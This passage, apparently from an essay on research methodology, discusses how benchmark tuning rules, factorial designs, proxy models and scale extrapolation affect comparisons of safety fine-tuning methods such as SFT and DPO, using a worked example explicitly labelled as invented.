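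AlgoPerf has two sets of rules. Under external tuning, entrants submit a range or list of settings to use for every task. The organisers try several and count the best result on each task, so the score resembles the expected best of n tries. Under self-tuning, entrants submit one configuration for all the tasks. An algorithm may adjust its own settings during training, but the time this takes counts against it.

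The tuning rules affected which algorithm won the first competition. Distributed Shampoo came first under external tuning, and Schedule-Free AdamW came first under self-tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that five entries beat the baseline under external tuning, but only the winner was competitive under self-tuning. Each set of rules had its own baseline, and scores under one set aren't comparable with scores under the other.

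*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) reports newer self-tuning results for 13 entries on nine tasks. The second-placed entry was listed as AdEMAMix, but its settings made it practically the same as AdamW, an older and widely used algorithm. Anyone who read only the names on the leaderboard would have credited the wrong method. The ranking also depended on the exact outcome measured, since Muon was sixth with the original targets but would have been first if every target had been 12% easier.

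A similar benchmark for safety training could fix the starting models, the harmful prompts and the judge, and ask entrants to submit a method with its tuning procedure. It would need a different scoring rule, because counting only the best run on each task would hide harmful runs. The organisers could publish the results of every version they sampled.

### When nobody can afford many versions

Nobody can pretrain dozens of versions of a frontier model, but safety fine-tuning can be much cheaper. Chen and colleagues' agents tried more than 50 ways of fine-tuning an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. A company with access to such a model can therefore sometimes test many versions, although long reinforcement learning runs may still be too expensive to repeat.

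When runs are expensive, researchers can get more from each one by varying several choices at once. Statisticians call this a factorial design. In this invented example, eight runs cover two methods, two datasets, two learning rates and two training lengths:

| Dataset | Learning rate | Harmful responses with SFT | Harmful responses with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low | 9% (1 epoch) | 7% (3 epochs) |
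| Second | Low | 8% (3 epochs) | 4% (1 epoch) |
| First | High | 16% (3 epochs) | 9% (1 epoch) |
| Second | High | 11% (1 epoch) | 8% (3 epochs) |
| Average | | 11% | 7% |

Across eight runs, the harmful response rate averages 4 points lower with DPO than with SFT. Each method has two runs with each dataset, learning rate and training length, so none of these choices favours one method by itself. In the same runs, the high learning rate raises the harmful response rate by 4 points on average, as much as the difference between the methods. The second dataset lowers it by 2.5 points, and training for three epochs raises it by 1.5.

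If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, each of these four differences has a standard error of 1.4 points. The usual alternative, starting from one run and changing one choice at a time, takes five runs, but each difference then has a standard error of 2.8 points because it compares only two runs. Reducing that to 1.4 points would require doing each run four times, for 20 runs in total.

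The smaller design uses only eight of the sixteen possible combinations, so the researchers can't separate some joint effects. For example, if DPO works especially well with the second dataset, they can't distinguish that from a joint effect of the learning rate and the training length. They should also set "low" and "high" relative to the usual learning rate for each method, since a rate that suits SFT may be far too high for DPO. Two datasets also can't represent all the datasets developers might use.

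Another way to save money is to experiment on smaller models, known as proxy models. König and colleagues cite a case in which runs with a thousandth of the compute accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters. But they also describe predictions that failed when the training data or other settings changed. Small models can't reveal a behaviour that appears only in larger ones, and testing only small models can't show whether the results will carry over to larger ones.

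Hernán and Robins describe a similar problem with surgeons. Suppose researchers want to know the effect of a heart transplant by a surgeon who has done at least ten in the past five years, but every surgeon in their data has done between five and nine. The researchers can use the data only if they assume that experience beyond five transplants makes no difference. Likewise, someone who uses results from a 7B model to make a claim about a frontier model has to assume that the effect stays the same or changes predictably with size.

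That assumption is risky for the methods compared here, since Gorbatovski et al. and Li both found that the gaps between methods changed with model size. A sensible compromise is to use small models to find which choices matter most, then run a few contrasting versions of each method on the large model. If the large model's results don't match the predictions from the small models, the researchers shouldn't use the small models to estimate results for the versions they didn't run on the large one.

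A laboratory that can test only one version of each method can still make a precise claim about those versions. For example, "DPO with this recipe gave 5% harmful responses on this model, and SFT with this recipe gave 9%" requires only two training runs, plus repeats to measure the noise from random seeds. If the laboratory plans to release a model trained with that DPO recipe, it may not need to know how DPO performs in general. Other developers can treat the result as evidence about one version of each method and combine it with results from elsewhere, as long as laboratories publish their full recipes and report the versions that failed as well as those that worked.
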